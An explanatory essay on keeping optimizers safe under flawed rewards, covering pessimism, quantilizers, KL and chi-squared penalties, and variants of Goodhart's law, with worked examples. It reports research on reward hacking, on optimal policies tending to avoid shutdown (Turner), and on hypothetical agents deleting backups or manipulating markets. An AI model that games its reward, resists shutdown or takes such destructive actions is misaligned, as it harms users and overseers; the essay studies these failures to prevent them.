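A deployed system usually learns again from the data that its own choices produced. Cief and colleagues call this the feedback loop and count the resulting bias among the main problems in learning from logs. Suppose a shop has two products. A is worth 1.0 per showing and has 100 readings. B is worth 1.5 and has 4. Each average happens to equal the true value, λ is 2, and the shop shows the product with the higher lower bound 100 times per round:

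| Round | Readings of A | Lower bound of A | Readings of B | Lower bound of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.86 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.91 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.94 | 4 | 0.50 |

Each round makes the shop more confident about A and adds no data about B, so A's lead grows. The shop loses 50 points per round, and its records don't show the loss.

A greedy shop can get stuck too, but less often. B's average over four readings has a standard error of 0.5. The greedy shop ignores B only if that average is below 1.0, which happens 16 percent of the time. The pessimistic shop ignores B if the average is below 1.8, which happens 73 percent of the time.

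The simplest remedy is to set aside some showings for products that the rule would not pick. If B gets 5 showings out of every 100 and its average stays at 1.5, then after two rounds its lower bound is 0.97 and A's is 0.88, and the shop switches. If B had been worth only 0.5, the shop would have lost 2.5 points per round during the trial. Testing takes longer when there are more candidates. At five showings per round, it would take 200 rounds to show each of 1,000 untried products once.

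An optimistic rule chooses trials better because it favors options that are both uncertain and promising. B's upper bound is 2.5 and A's is 1.2, so the shop tries B at once. People can also choose what to try. If an editor features B for a week, the shop gets readings that its pessimistic rule would never have collected.

### Familiarity as protection

Some researchers want an agent to avoid the unfamiliar. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start from the problem that the designers of an advanced agent can't list every way it might cause harm. The designers wouldn't need such a list if the agent avoided doing anything for the first time. Cohen and Hutter write that "the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty".

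Their agent considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it gathers experience. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β, then follows the plan with the best worst case among them. Suppose three models have probabilities of 90, 7 and 3 percent. A familiar plan earns 0.5 under all of them, while a new plan earns 0.9, 0.8 and 0. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps the first two models and takes the new plan, whose worst case is 0.8. With β = 0.98, it keeps all three and takes the familiar plan.

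Such an agent explores very little, so it can defer to a mentor, either a trusted person or a policy known to be safe. It always defers when every plan has a worst case of zero. Otherwise, it defers with a probability that depends on how much more the mentor might earn. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls toward zero.

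Their main theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, within a broad class of events that a computer could recognize. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take a model that matches the true world exactly until E happens, after which every reward is zero.
2. As long as E hasn't happened, this model has predicted everything as well as the true one, so the evidence never lowers its probability relative to the true model's.
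3. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps this model, and any plan that causes E immediately has a worst case of zero.
4. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

The chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the other model's initial probability divided by w. If c and w are both 0.01, keeping this bound to 1 percent requires a β of at least 0.999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first would raise w, and at w = 0.9, with c still 0.01, a β of 0.99991 is enough.

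The designers don't have to describe E to the agent, but the β they need depends on c, which they can't calculate for a catastrophe they haven't thought of. The proof also requires the true world to be among the agent's models. The performance guarantees apply only in the long run, and the agent is practical to compute only when its set of models is very simple.

An experiment by Li and colleagues gives some support for using familiarity as protection. They deleted every step that violated a safety rule from the records of 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks, then ran ATAC without giving it the rule. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on 9 tasks. The best specialized safety algorithm for each task did so on 7, though it earned more reward than ATAC on 11. On four circling tasks, ATAC's violations were about three to six times the limit.

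### What familiarity keeps out

Cohen and Hutter's theorem applies to every unprecedented event, good or bad. A sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves both untried medical treatments and unprecedented disasters to the mentor. The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among the actions the mentor might take. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero. If the mentor causes harm once, that harm has a precedent, and the theorem no longer covers it.

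Some options may also be familiar because of prejudice or accident. Suppose an employer has records of 10,000 hires from one college and 10 from another, and 90 percent of each group did well. With λ = 2, the lower bounds are 0.89 and 0.71, so the employer keeps hiring from the first college. Changing the definition of doing well would change both groups' scores but not the number of records for each. Li and colleagues warn that offline learners can pick up racial and gender biases from their data for this reason, and that relabeling the data with different rewards can't easily correct them.

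The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust whoever produced the record and how much harm a failed trial does. A shop that shows a bad product five times loses a few clicks, so it has little reason to exclude unfamiliar products. If a failed trial could be catastrophic, the case for leaving first attempts to a mentor is much stronger, provided the mentor can recognize the danger. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, so their agent relies on pessimism instead of the mentor's intervention to prevent one.

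## How does pessimism compare with keeping the optimizer close to trusted behavior?

Pessimism keeps an optimizer near familiar options only because those options have the most data. Other methods directly limit how far the optimizer can move from a reference policy, a source of behavior that the designers already trust. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring part of the reference policy's behavior. KL regularization penalizes the optimizer for departing from the reference policy, as in the PPO objective described earlier. Neither method requires an estimate of how uncertain each option's score is, but both require a safe reference policy.

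### How a quantilizer limits harm

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarizes in *New paper* (2015). A q-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one of these at random in proportion to how often the reference policy takes it. With q = 1, it imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions the reference policy sometimes takes.

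MIRI gives the example of a system that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. In this made-up version, the reference is how human traders behave:

| Plan | Expected profit | Reference | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an index fund | 5 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on one industry | 7 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research single companies | 10 | 9% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
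| Borrow money to invest | 15 | 0.9% | 9% | 90% | 0 |
| Manipulate the market | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |

With q = 0.1, the average profit rises from 6.2 to about 11.4, and the chance of manipulation rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

The guarantee follows from one fact. Keeping a fraction q of the reference's behavior and rescaling it to 100 percent makes any action at most 1/q times more likely. If D(a) is the reference's probability of action a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's, and harm is never negative, then

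expected harm = sum of Q(a) × harm(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) × harm(a)

The last sum is the reference's expected harm. If the reference causes a disaster one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer causes it at most one time in ten thousand. Taylor also shows that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

The proxy doesn't appear in the proof, so the bound holds however wrong the proxy is. This is the main advantage of staying close to trusted behavior over pessimism, which fails when every member of an ensemble overrates the same answer. Best-of-N has a similar bound, because the chance that at least one of N draws is harmful is at most N times the chance for a single draw.

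The quantilizer's guarantee is weaker in other ways. It limits harm relative to the reference but doesn't ensure a good result. More data don't improve the factor 1/q, whereas a pessimist's margins shrink with every reading. A quantilizer also can't choose an action that the reference never takes.

### Where the quantilizer's guarantee stops

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) models the true objective as the sum of the proxy and an implicit part, which covers everything the designers left out. Suppose the implicit part can only lower an action's value, and lowers it by k on average under the reference. A quantilizer's average true value is then at least its average proxy score minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

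The result changes if the implicit part can also raise an action's value, because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the reference's average. Suppose 99 percent of the traders' plans have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1 percent have a hidden harm of 100. The average is −0.01, so the traders look almost harmless. If the harmful plans are also the most profitable, a 0.01-quantilizer picks only those plans and incurs the hidden harm of 100 every time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms have no limit, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or plain maximization has the best guarantee.

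Taylor found that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten moves, each of which the reference makes one time in ten, and so completes the plan one time in ten billion. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each move separately may pick the harmful move every time and complete the plan. If it ranked whole ten-move plans instead, it would pick this one at most one time in a billion, but it would have to evaluate the plans in advance.

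*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) analyzes quantilizers in problems with many steps. A corrupted reward misreports the true reward in some situations, for example because a sensor is broken. Suppose 1 percent of situations falsely show the highest reward. A maximizer goes straight to one of them. A quantilizer that picks at random among the tenth of situations with the highest observed reward ends up in a false one at most 10 percent of the time. The analysis assumes the agent can always get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible mistakes.

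Another objection is that an agent content with a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. MIRI answers that a quantilizer won't do this if the reference makes such delegation very unlikely. The protection has to come from the reference, because weakening the optimizer may not be enough. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that in many environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids being shut down, and that this tendency also holds for a wide range of procedures that don't optimize perfectly.

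Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a hopper robot had to move forward but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the maximizer leaned over and fell. Maximizers exploited the other two proxies as well. A car that had to reach a finish line stayed on a nearby hill, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only on hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two. The guarantee applied only to pinball.

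### Why a KL limit is looser than a quantilizer

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by exp(proxy/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the traders, β = 20 makes market manipulation 9.8 percent likely, and β = 10 makes it 92 percent likely. If the expected profit from manipulation were 200 instead of 100, its probability at β = 20 would be 94 percent. This change would not affect either quantilizer, because they use only the ranking of the proxy scores.

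A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6, from its reference. Other policies with the same divergence can be far more dangerous. If a policy raises the probability of a one-in-a-million action to p and otherwise copies the reference, its divergence is very nearly

p × ln(p/0.000001) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

This equals 4.6 when p is 38 percent, so a limit of 4.6 on the divergence allows the action 38 percent of the time, while the quantilizer takes it at most 0.01 percent of the time. The quantilizer limits the factor by which any action's probability can grow, whereas a KL limit applies only to the average logarithm of that factor, and a logarithm grows slowly.

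### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when a KL penalty is enough to make a flawed reward useful. The answer depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t³. A policy can raise its average score by making these extreme answers slightly more common:

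| Threshold t | Chance of a larger error under the reference | Chance under the new policy | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

A higher threshold gives the same gain for less divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are heavy-tailed, the gain can be as large as we like while the divergence goes to zero. The policy changes so few answers that the average true quality hardly moves, as long as quality isn't also heavy-tailed. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of 112.5.

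A KL penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality and error both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy under a penalty with weight β raises each by 1/β, so half of the proxy's gain is a gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality then rises without limit as β falls, if quality has no upper limit.

They also analyze an optimizer that accepts any answer with a score above a threshold, which is how a quantilizer works. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have the heavy tail described above. The average quality of the accepted answers is about 1.1 when q is 2.8 percent, 0.3 when q is 0.1 percent, and 0.03 when q is one in a million. A very strict quantilizer is therefore barely better than its reference, because errors account for nearly all the top scores.

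Pessimism reduces the errors themselves. If each of five reward models has a one in a thousand chance of overrating an answer by more than 10, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five do so is one in 10¹⁵. Taking the lowest score therefore removes nearly all the extreme overestimates. If the models share the same error, taking the lowest score doesn't help, because the chance is still one in a thousand.

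Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models by scoring random text and text from a language model, and found little evidence of them. They also searched for word sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1 percent of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points, with a divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

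Overoptimization can still happen with light-tailed errors if the errors depend on quality. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers exactly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers, whose average quality is zero. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between error and quality probably explains the overoptimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured.

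One remedy is to cap the reward. This prevents a policy from gaining much through rare extreme scores, but it can also make the reward wrong. For example, capping a stock-trading agent's reward removes its incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

### When the reference is only an imitation

A language model's reference policy is usually a model trained to predict text, not the people whose behavior the designers trust. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters. Suppose a trusted employee would never delete the company's backups, but an imitator in an unfamiliar situation gives that action a 1 percent probability because its data don't show whether the employee would do it. A policy that matches the imitator, deleting the backups 1 percent of the time, has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence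 from the employee.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could produce the demonstrator's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument is:

1. Take any such program and add an instruction to start maximizing the reward once some event happens for the first time.
2. Until the event happens, the altered program makes the same predictions as the original, so no data can lower its weight relative to the original's.
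3. If the instruction is 20 bits long, the altered program has at least about a millionth of the original's weight.
4. When the event happens, a policy that maximizes the reward has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits, or 14 in the natural-logarithm units used here, for the rest of its life.

The bound doesn't depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved or how much data the imitator had. With more data, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets. A tight enough limit on lifetime divergence would still prevent the failure. But Xu and colleagues measured a divergence of 9.2 for a PPO policy summarizing single posts, even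 with a KL penalty, so an agent that diverged by a similar amount on each task would pass 14 within two tasks.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids new events because it can't rule out a hypothesis that predicts zero reward after them. An optimizer with a KL penalty instead exploits the altered program, which the imitator can't rule out.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with reinforcement learning, using the predictive model Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. The reference gave simple behaviors more probability than it should have, and the trained policy exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic and say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

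Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give the same event. A limit of 0.05 lets a policy do anything 5 percent of the time, even if the reference policy imitates the demonstrator perfectly.

The proposed solution is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the demonstrator would do. This is pessimism again, applied to the reference instead of the reward. The imitator needs a good measure of its own uncertainty, and the ideal version requires too much computation to test.

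### A distance that measures uncertainty

The divergence from a reference can serve as an uncertainty estimate if the reference also produced the data. Let C be the average, over the policy's answers, of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference's answers. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

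error in the policy's average score ≤ √C × ε

The chi-squared divergence is C − 1 under its usual definition, so penalizing it approximates a lower bound on the policy's value. KL doesn't work as well, as the policies from the earlier comparison show. With ε = 0.1, they have these limits:

| Policy | KL divergence | C | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 4.6 | 100 | 1.0 |
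| Gives a one-in-a-million answer 38 percent of the time | 4.6 | about 145,000 | 38 |

The last limit can be reached. A reward model that overrates the one-in-a-million answer by 100 points and makes no other mistakes has an ε of exactly 0.1.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this idea in χPO, which changes one line of direct preference optimization. They prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, and so is never much worse than the reference, whereas methods with a KL penalty generally need data that cover every candidate policy. They conclude that overoptimization often comes from poor use of data that already contain the information needed to avoid it.

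In an independent comparison, Xu and colleagues tested their own implementation of χPO and found little practical advantage over DPO. χPO's summaries beat human ones 39.2 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for DPO's. On the movie-review task, χPO scored 92.8 and DPO 95.0. The theory behind χPO also treats people's preferences as the true objective, so the method doesn't correct for labelers who prefer padded answers.

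### Using both

Experiments disagree on whether a pessimistic reward still needs a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues ran PPO with and without one, on an ordinary reward model and on one that their method, PET, had made pessimistic. The table shows how often the summaries beat human ones, with the KL divergence from the reference in brackets:

| Reward model | No KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
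| Ordinary | 7.2% (193) | 40.2% (9) |
| After PET | 40.8% (114) | 36.0% (12) |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward led to very bad summaries, while the pessimistic reward led to good ones far from the reference. Xu and colleagues conclude that KL regularization is too pessimistic here because it excludes good policies. But the best result with PET is only 0.6 points above the best without it, so the evidence that PET can replace the penalty is stronger than the evidence that it improves on it.

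In the ensemble tests by Coste and colleagues, by contrast, the pessimistic rules needed a small KL penalty to stop PPO from overoptimizing. This may be because PET searches for overrated answers directly, while an ensemble relies on disagreement among its members. The two teams also used different tasks, models and judges, so the results don't show which method is more robust.

Recent theory suggests that pessimism matters most when the KL penalty is weak. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses among A actions in each of S situations, using n readings from the reference policy. The learner is scored on reward minus β times the KL divergence. The paper's algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each action's average reading to get a lower bound, then multiplies the reference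 policy's probabilities by exp(lower bound/β).

C\* again measures how well the data cover the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm's shortfall is at most SAC\*/(βn) when the KL penalty is strong and √(SAC\*/n) when it is weak. With S = 10 situations, A = 10 actions, C\* = 2 and n = 20,000 readings, the bound is 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.1 at any β below 0.1. Ji and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

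One bound for a method with a KL penalty but no pessimism is worse than the pessimistic one by a factor of roughly exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A strong KL penalty therefore makes pessimism almost unnecessary, at least in these bounds.

The shortfall is the distance from the best policy under the penalized score, not under the true objective. With a strong penalty, the best penalized policy is close to the reference, so the policy the learner quickly finds may not be much better than the reference. The theory also assumes that each reading is the true reward plus random noise, so it doesn't cover the errors that Kwa and colleagues study.

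| Method | What it has to assume | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the proxy | The bound is valid for every option | Regret of at most twice the best option's margin | All the reward models overrate the same answer |
| q-quantilizer | The reference's expected harm is low, and hidden benefits don't mask hidden harms | Expected harm at most 1/q times the reference's | It takes many steps in a row, or the top scores are mostly errors |
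| KL penalty | Errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and the reference really is the trusted policy | Quality rises as the penalty falls | Rare extreme scores add little divergence, or an imitator can't rule out harmful actions |
| Chi-squared penalty | The reward model is accurate on average over the reference's answers | Nearly as good as any policy the data cover | The labels themselves are wrong |
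| Lower bound with a KL penalty | Readings are noisy measurements of the true reward | Close to the best penalized policy | The best penalized policy is barely better than the reference |

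## Which kinds of Goodhart failure can pessimism address?

Pessimism can address a Goodhart failure only if the chooser's uncertainty covers the way the proxy fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In all of them, optimizing a proxy breaks its statistical relationship to the goal. The variants have different causes, and several can occur together.

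### Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height. The tallest of 100 candidates is about 2.5 standard deviations above average in height. If the correlation between height and ability is 0.6, that candidate is only about 1.5 standard deviations above average in ability.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that this variant "cannot be avoided", while Demski and Garrabrant consider it the easiest to beat, using a Bayesian adjustment. Both claims are true. A coach who multiplies each height score by 0.6 will estimate ability correctly on average, but the tallest candidate still probably isn't the best player.

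A lower bound doesn't help a coach who picks players by height, because height predicts every candidate's ability with the same error. It would help if the coach used scouts' ratings, some based on 40 games and others on two, and knew which ratings were noisier.

### When the noise depends on the goal

Noise can do much more damage if its distribution depends on how good the option is. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that optimizing a proxy can then be infinitely harmful, even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. In their construction, worse options have heavier-tailed errors. Very high scores therefore come mostly from very bad options, and the average quality of the selected options falls without limit as the required score rises.

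A simpler made-up case works similarly. Suppose 99 percent of options are worth 0, and their errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1 percent are worth −10. Their errors have the same mean and standard deviation, but they are +100 one time in 10,000 and about −0.01 otherwise.

| Score required | Share of accepted options that are bad | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
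| None | 1% | −0.1 |
| Above 3 | 0.07% | −0.007 |
| Above 4 | 3% | −0.3 |
| Above 5 | 78% | −7.8 |
| Above 6 | 99.9% | −10 |

Mild selection on the proxy screens out most of the bad options, but strict selection accepts almost only bad ones. Subtracting λ standard deviations from each option's score doesn't help, because every option has the same standard deviation, so the ranking stays the same. Taking the lowest of several scores for each option does help, but only if the scores' errors are independent.

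El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that selecting strictly on a proxy may backfire even when the proxy correlates highly with the goal. For a goal with a limited range and independent heavy-tailed errors, they estimate that with a correlation of 0.99, selection may backfire once it is stricter than roughly the top 14 percent of options. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

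Dependence between error and goal can be harmless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as the proxy rises, no matter how the goal and error depend on each other. It also gives an example with a heavy-tailed error in which optimization drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster in that example when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone isn't enough to judge how dangerous a proxy is.

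### Extremal: the relationship changes outside the data

In the extremal variant, optimization pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose a farmer has 300 readings, each with a typical error of 1, from fields given between 0 and 1 bag of fertilizer, and can use at most 10 bags per field. The true gain from x bags is 10x − x², which peaks at 25 with 5 bags and falls back to zero at 10.

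A straight line fits these readings well because the curve barely bends between 0 and 1. The table compares it with a model that allows for curvature, using λ = 2 and the average fit of each:

| Model | Estimated gain at 10 bags | Lower bound at 10 bags | Dose with the highest lower bound | True gain at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 92.5 | 90.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Curve | 0 | −96 | 2.6 | 19.2 |

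Pessimism works well with the curve because a small error in the estimated curvature matters a lot at high doses, so the penalty grows quickly outside the data. With the straight line, the penalty at 10 bags is only 2, and the pessimistic farmer makes the same mistake as a greedy one. More readings between 0 and 1 would shrink that penalty further.

The other cause is a change of regime, where a model that is correct for the observed range fails beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Several gauges of the same design would share this error, but a penalty for distance from past readings would still discourage relying on them in extreme winds, because the penalty doesn't depend on the gauges being right. Demski and Garrabrant warn that extremal failures can come with little or no warning, since the proxy may work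 perfectly under weak optimization.

### Causal: acting on the proxy breaks the link

A proxy can predict the goal accurately until someone acts on it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in test-taking skills, which raises their scores but makes the scores less informative about anything else. Their other example is a planner who builds so many windmills that they slow the wind.

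Suppose records of 10,000 students show a correlation of 0.8 between test scores and reading ability, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.81. A school can either coach students in test technique, which raises scores by 1 standard deviation, or give reading lessons, which raise them by 0.5. If a higher score always meant proportionally higher ability, coaching would raise ability by at least 0.79 and reading lessons by about 0.4. A pessimist who considers only the uncertainty in the correlation therefore chooses coaching.

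The records fit a second explanation equally well, in which reading ability raises scores but coaching in technique doesn't raise reading ability. Under this explanation, coaching is worth 0 and reading lessons are still worth about 0.4. A pessimist who considers both explanations compares a worst case of 0 for coaching with about 0.4 for the lessons, and chooses the lessons. More records of uncoached students can't show which explanation is right, but coaching a few students and testing their reading can.

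A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how large such an error can be. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the user has already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift, though its correlation with the goal is 0.8 across the candidate algorithms. The algorithm with the best proxy score gets 61,099 on the proxy but has a true score of 986. The algorithm with the best true score gets 56,539 on both. A chooser who scored each algorithm under both the proxy's drift rate and the true one, and used the lower score, would therefore prefer the second algorithm. But that chooser would have to include the true drift rate among the possibilities.

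Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a causal failure doesn't require any uncertainty. The planner may have an exact model of today's wind but not consider how the windmills will affect it, in which case there is no uncertainty to penalize.

### Adversarial: someone shapes the options

In the adversarial variant, another party responds to the proxy. The standard example is a story from colonial India, where officials supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

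Lower bounds make some kinds of cheating harder. In the restaurant example, a new restaurant needs only one fake five-star review to beat the established one's average of 4.8. Under the lower bound, it needs 58 with λ = 2 and 104 with λ = 3. But a restaurant that can buy 104 reviews still ranks first, and the rule treats its rating as reliable because it has so many reviews.

The penalty was designed for errors that arise by chance, so it doesn't stop an opponent who chooses errors it misses. If the rule penalizes small samples, the opponent will supply a large one, and if it penalizes disagreement among reward models, the opponent will look for answers that all of them score too highly. Banks that calculate their own risk for a regulator have a similar opportunity. Taking the worst case over a set of models protects against an opponent only if the set includes models in which the opponent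 produced the evidence.

### What a worst-case rule costs

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why a slightly wrong reward can cause harm. Each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates. The reward function sets the weights, so each reward function corresponds to a direction. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides.

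Take a two-dimensional example in which the proxy points straight up and the true reward points 60 degrees to the right of it. The optimizer starts at (0, 0) and climbs to (0, 1), where it hits a sloping ceiling. The only way to raise the proxy further is to slide up and to the left along the ceiling, to a corner at (−1, 2):

| Point | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
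| Corner (−1, 2) | 2 | 0.13 |

The true reward rises, then falls. Karwowski and colleagues suppose that the designer knows only that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy, and they derive a rule for when to stop. If the optimizer moves at an angle φ to the proxy, the worst reward in the set is at an angle of φ + θ to the movement. That reward falls if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, so the optimizer should stop when

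proxy gained per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction vector

Along the ceiling, φ is 45 degrees and the gain per unit is 0.71. With θ = 60 degrees, sin θ is 0.87, which is more than the gain, so the optimizer stops at the ceiling. With θ = 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, which is less than the gain, so it continues to the corner. Continuing is right for every reward within 30 degrees of the proxy.

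If the true reward instead points 60 degrees to the left of the proxy, stopping at the ceiling still yields 0.5, but continuing to the corner would yield 1.87. The rule stops in the same place because it has no information that distinguishes the two cases.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on small simulated environments, such as grids, random networks of states and a walk beside a cliff. Optimizing the proxy eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3 percent of their experiments. The rule prevented this every time, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smallest in the random networks, where the median was about 0.1 percent, and largest beside the cliff. It also tended to be smaller when θ was small. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

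These tests gave the rule the correct value of the angle θ. If the true reward is further from the proxy than θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. If θ is larger than necessary, the optimizer avoids the decline but stops too early. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from a sample of expert judgments of the true reward.

### Rewards the designer might have meant

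A set of plausible rewards can also come from the circumstances in which the designer wrote the proxy. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a robot whose designer expected only dirt paths, grass and a target. The designer's reward favors reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The designer never thought of lava, so the reward doesn't account for it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive through lava.

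Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one:

1. It works out how the written reward would make it behave in the environment the designer had in mind.
2. It gives each candidate for the true reward more probability if that behavior would score well under it.
3. It draws a sample of candidates and plans for the worst of them.

The training environment has no lava, so candidate reward functions that value lava at −10, 0 and +10 all lead to the same behavior there and are equally plausible. The robot plans for the worst of these values, −10, and drives around the lava.

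The method also worked when the robot had no category for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. The designer's reward came from a formula fitted to examples of dirt, grass and targets, so its value for lava was arbitrary. The robot still avoided lava, because the rewards that fit the training behavior gave it different values. The robot did less well when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three known types, since the classifier could label lava as a target. Among the four variants, the lava case is an extremal failure in which uncertainty does grow outside the data.

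Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two limits. The robot avoids good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. It also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its color values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what the designer wanted.

The worst case also depends on where each reward's zero is set. Suppose going somewhere is better than staying by 3 under one candidate reward and worse by 1 under another. If staying counts as 0 under both, going has a worst case of −1, so the robot stays. If going counts as 0 under both, staying has a worst case of −3, so the robot goes, even though the designer's preferences are the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the zero at the average behavior in training, but they expect the right choice to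 depend on the situation.

### How wide should the plausible set be?

Adding a model to the set can lower an option's worst case but never raise it. If the set is too narrow, it may leave out the true model, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. As the set grows, unfamiliar options usually lose the most, until the chooser prefers the default to everything else.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make the trade-off explicit. They consider every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r under a trusted reference policy. A new policy's guaranteed improvement over the reference is then

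r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

where P is the new policy's average proxy score in standard deviations above the reference, and χ² is its chi-squared divergence from the reference. For a policy with P = 2 and χ² = 9, the guarantee is:

| Assumed correlation r | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.83 |
| 0.7 | −0.20 |
| 0.4 | −1.25 |

A designer who assumes a correlation of 0.7 would keep the reference policy rather than adopt this one. A designer who assumes 0.9 would adopt it, and could end up 1.25 worse off if the correlation is really 0.4. The guarantee covers only situations that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the correlation does not bound the true reward, so the worst case is unlimited.

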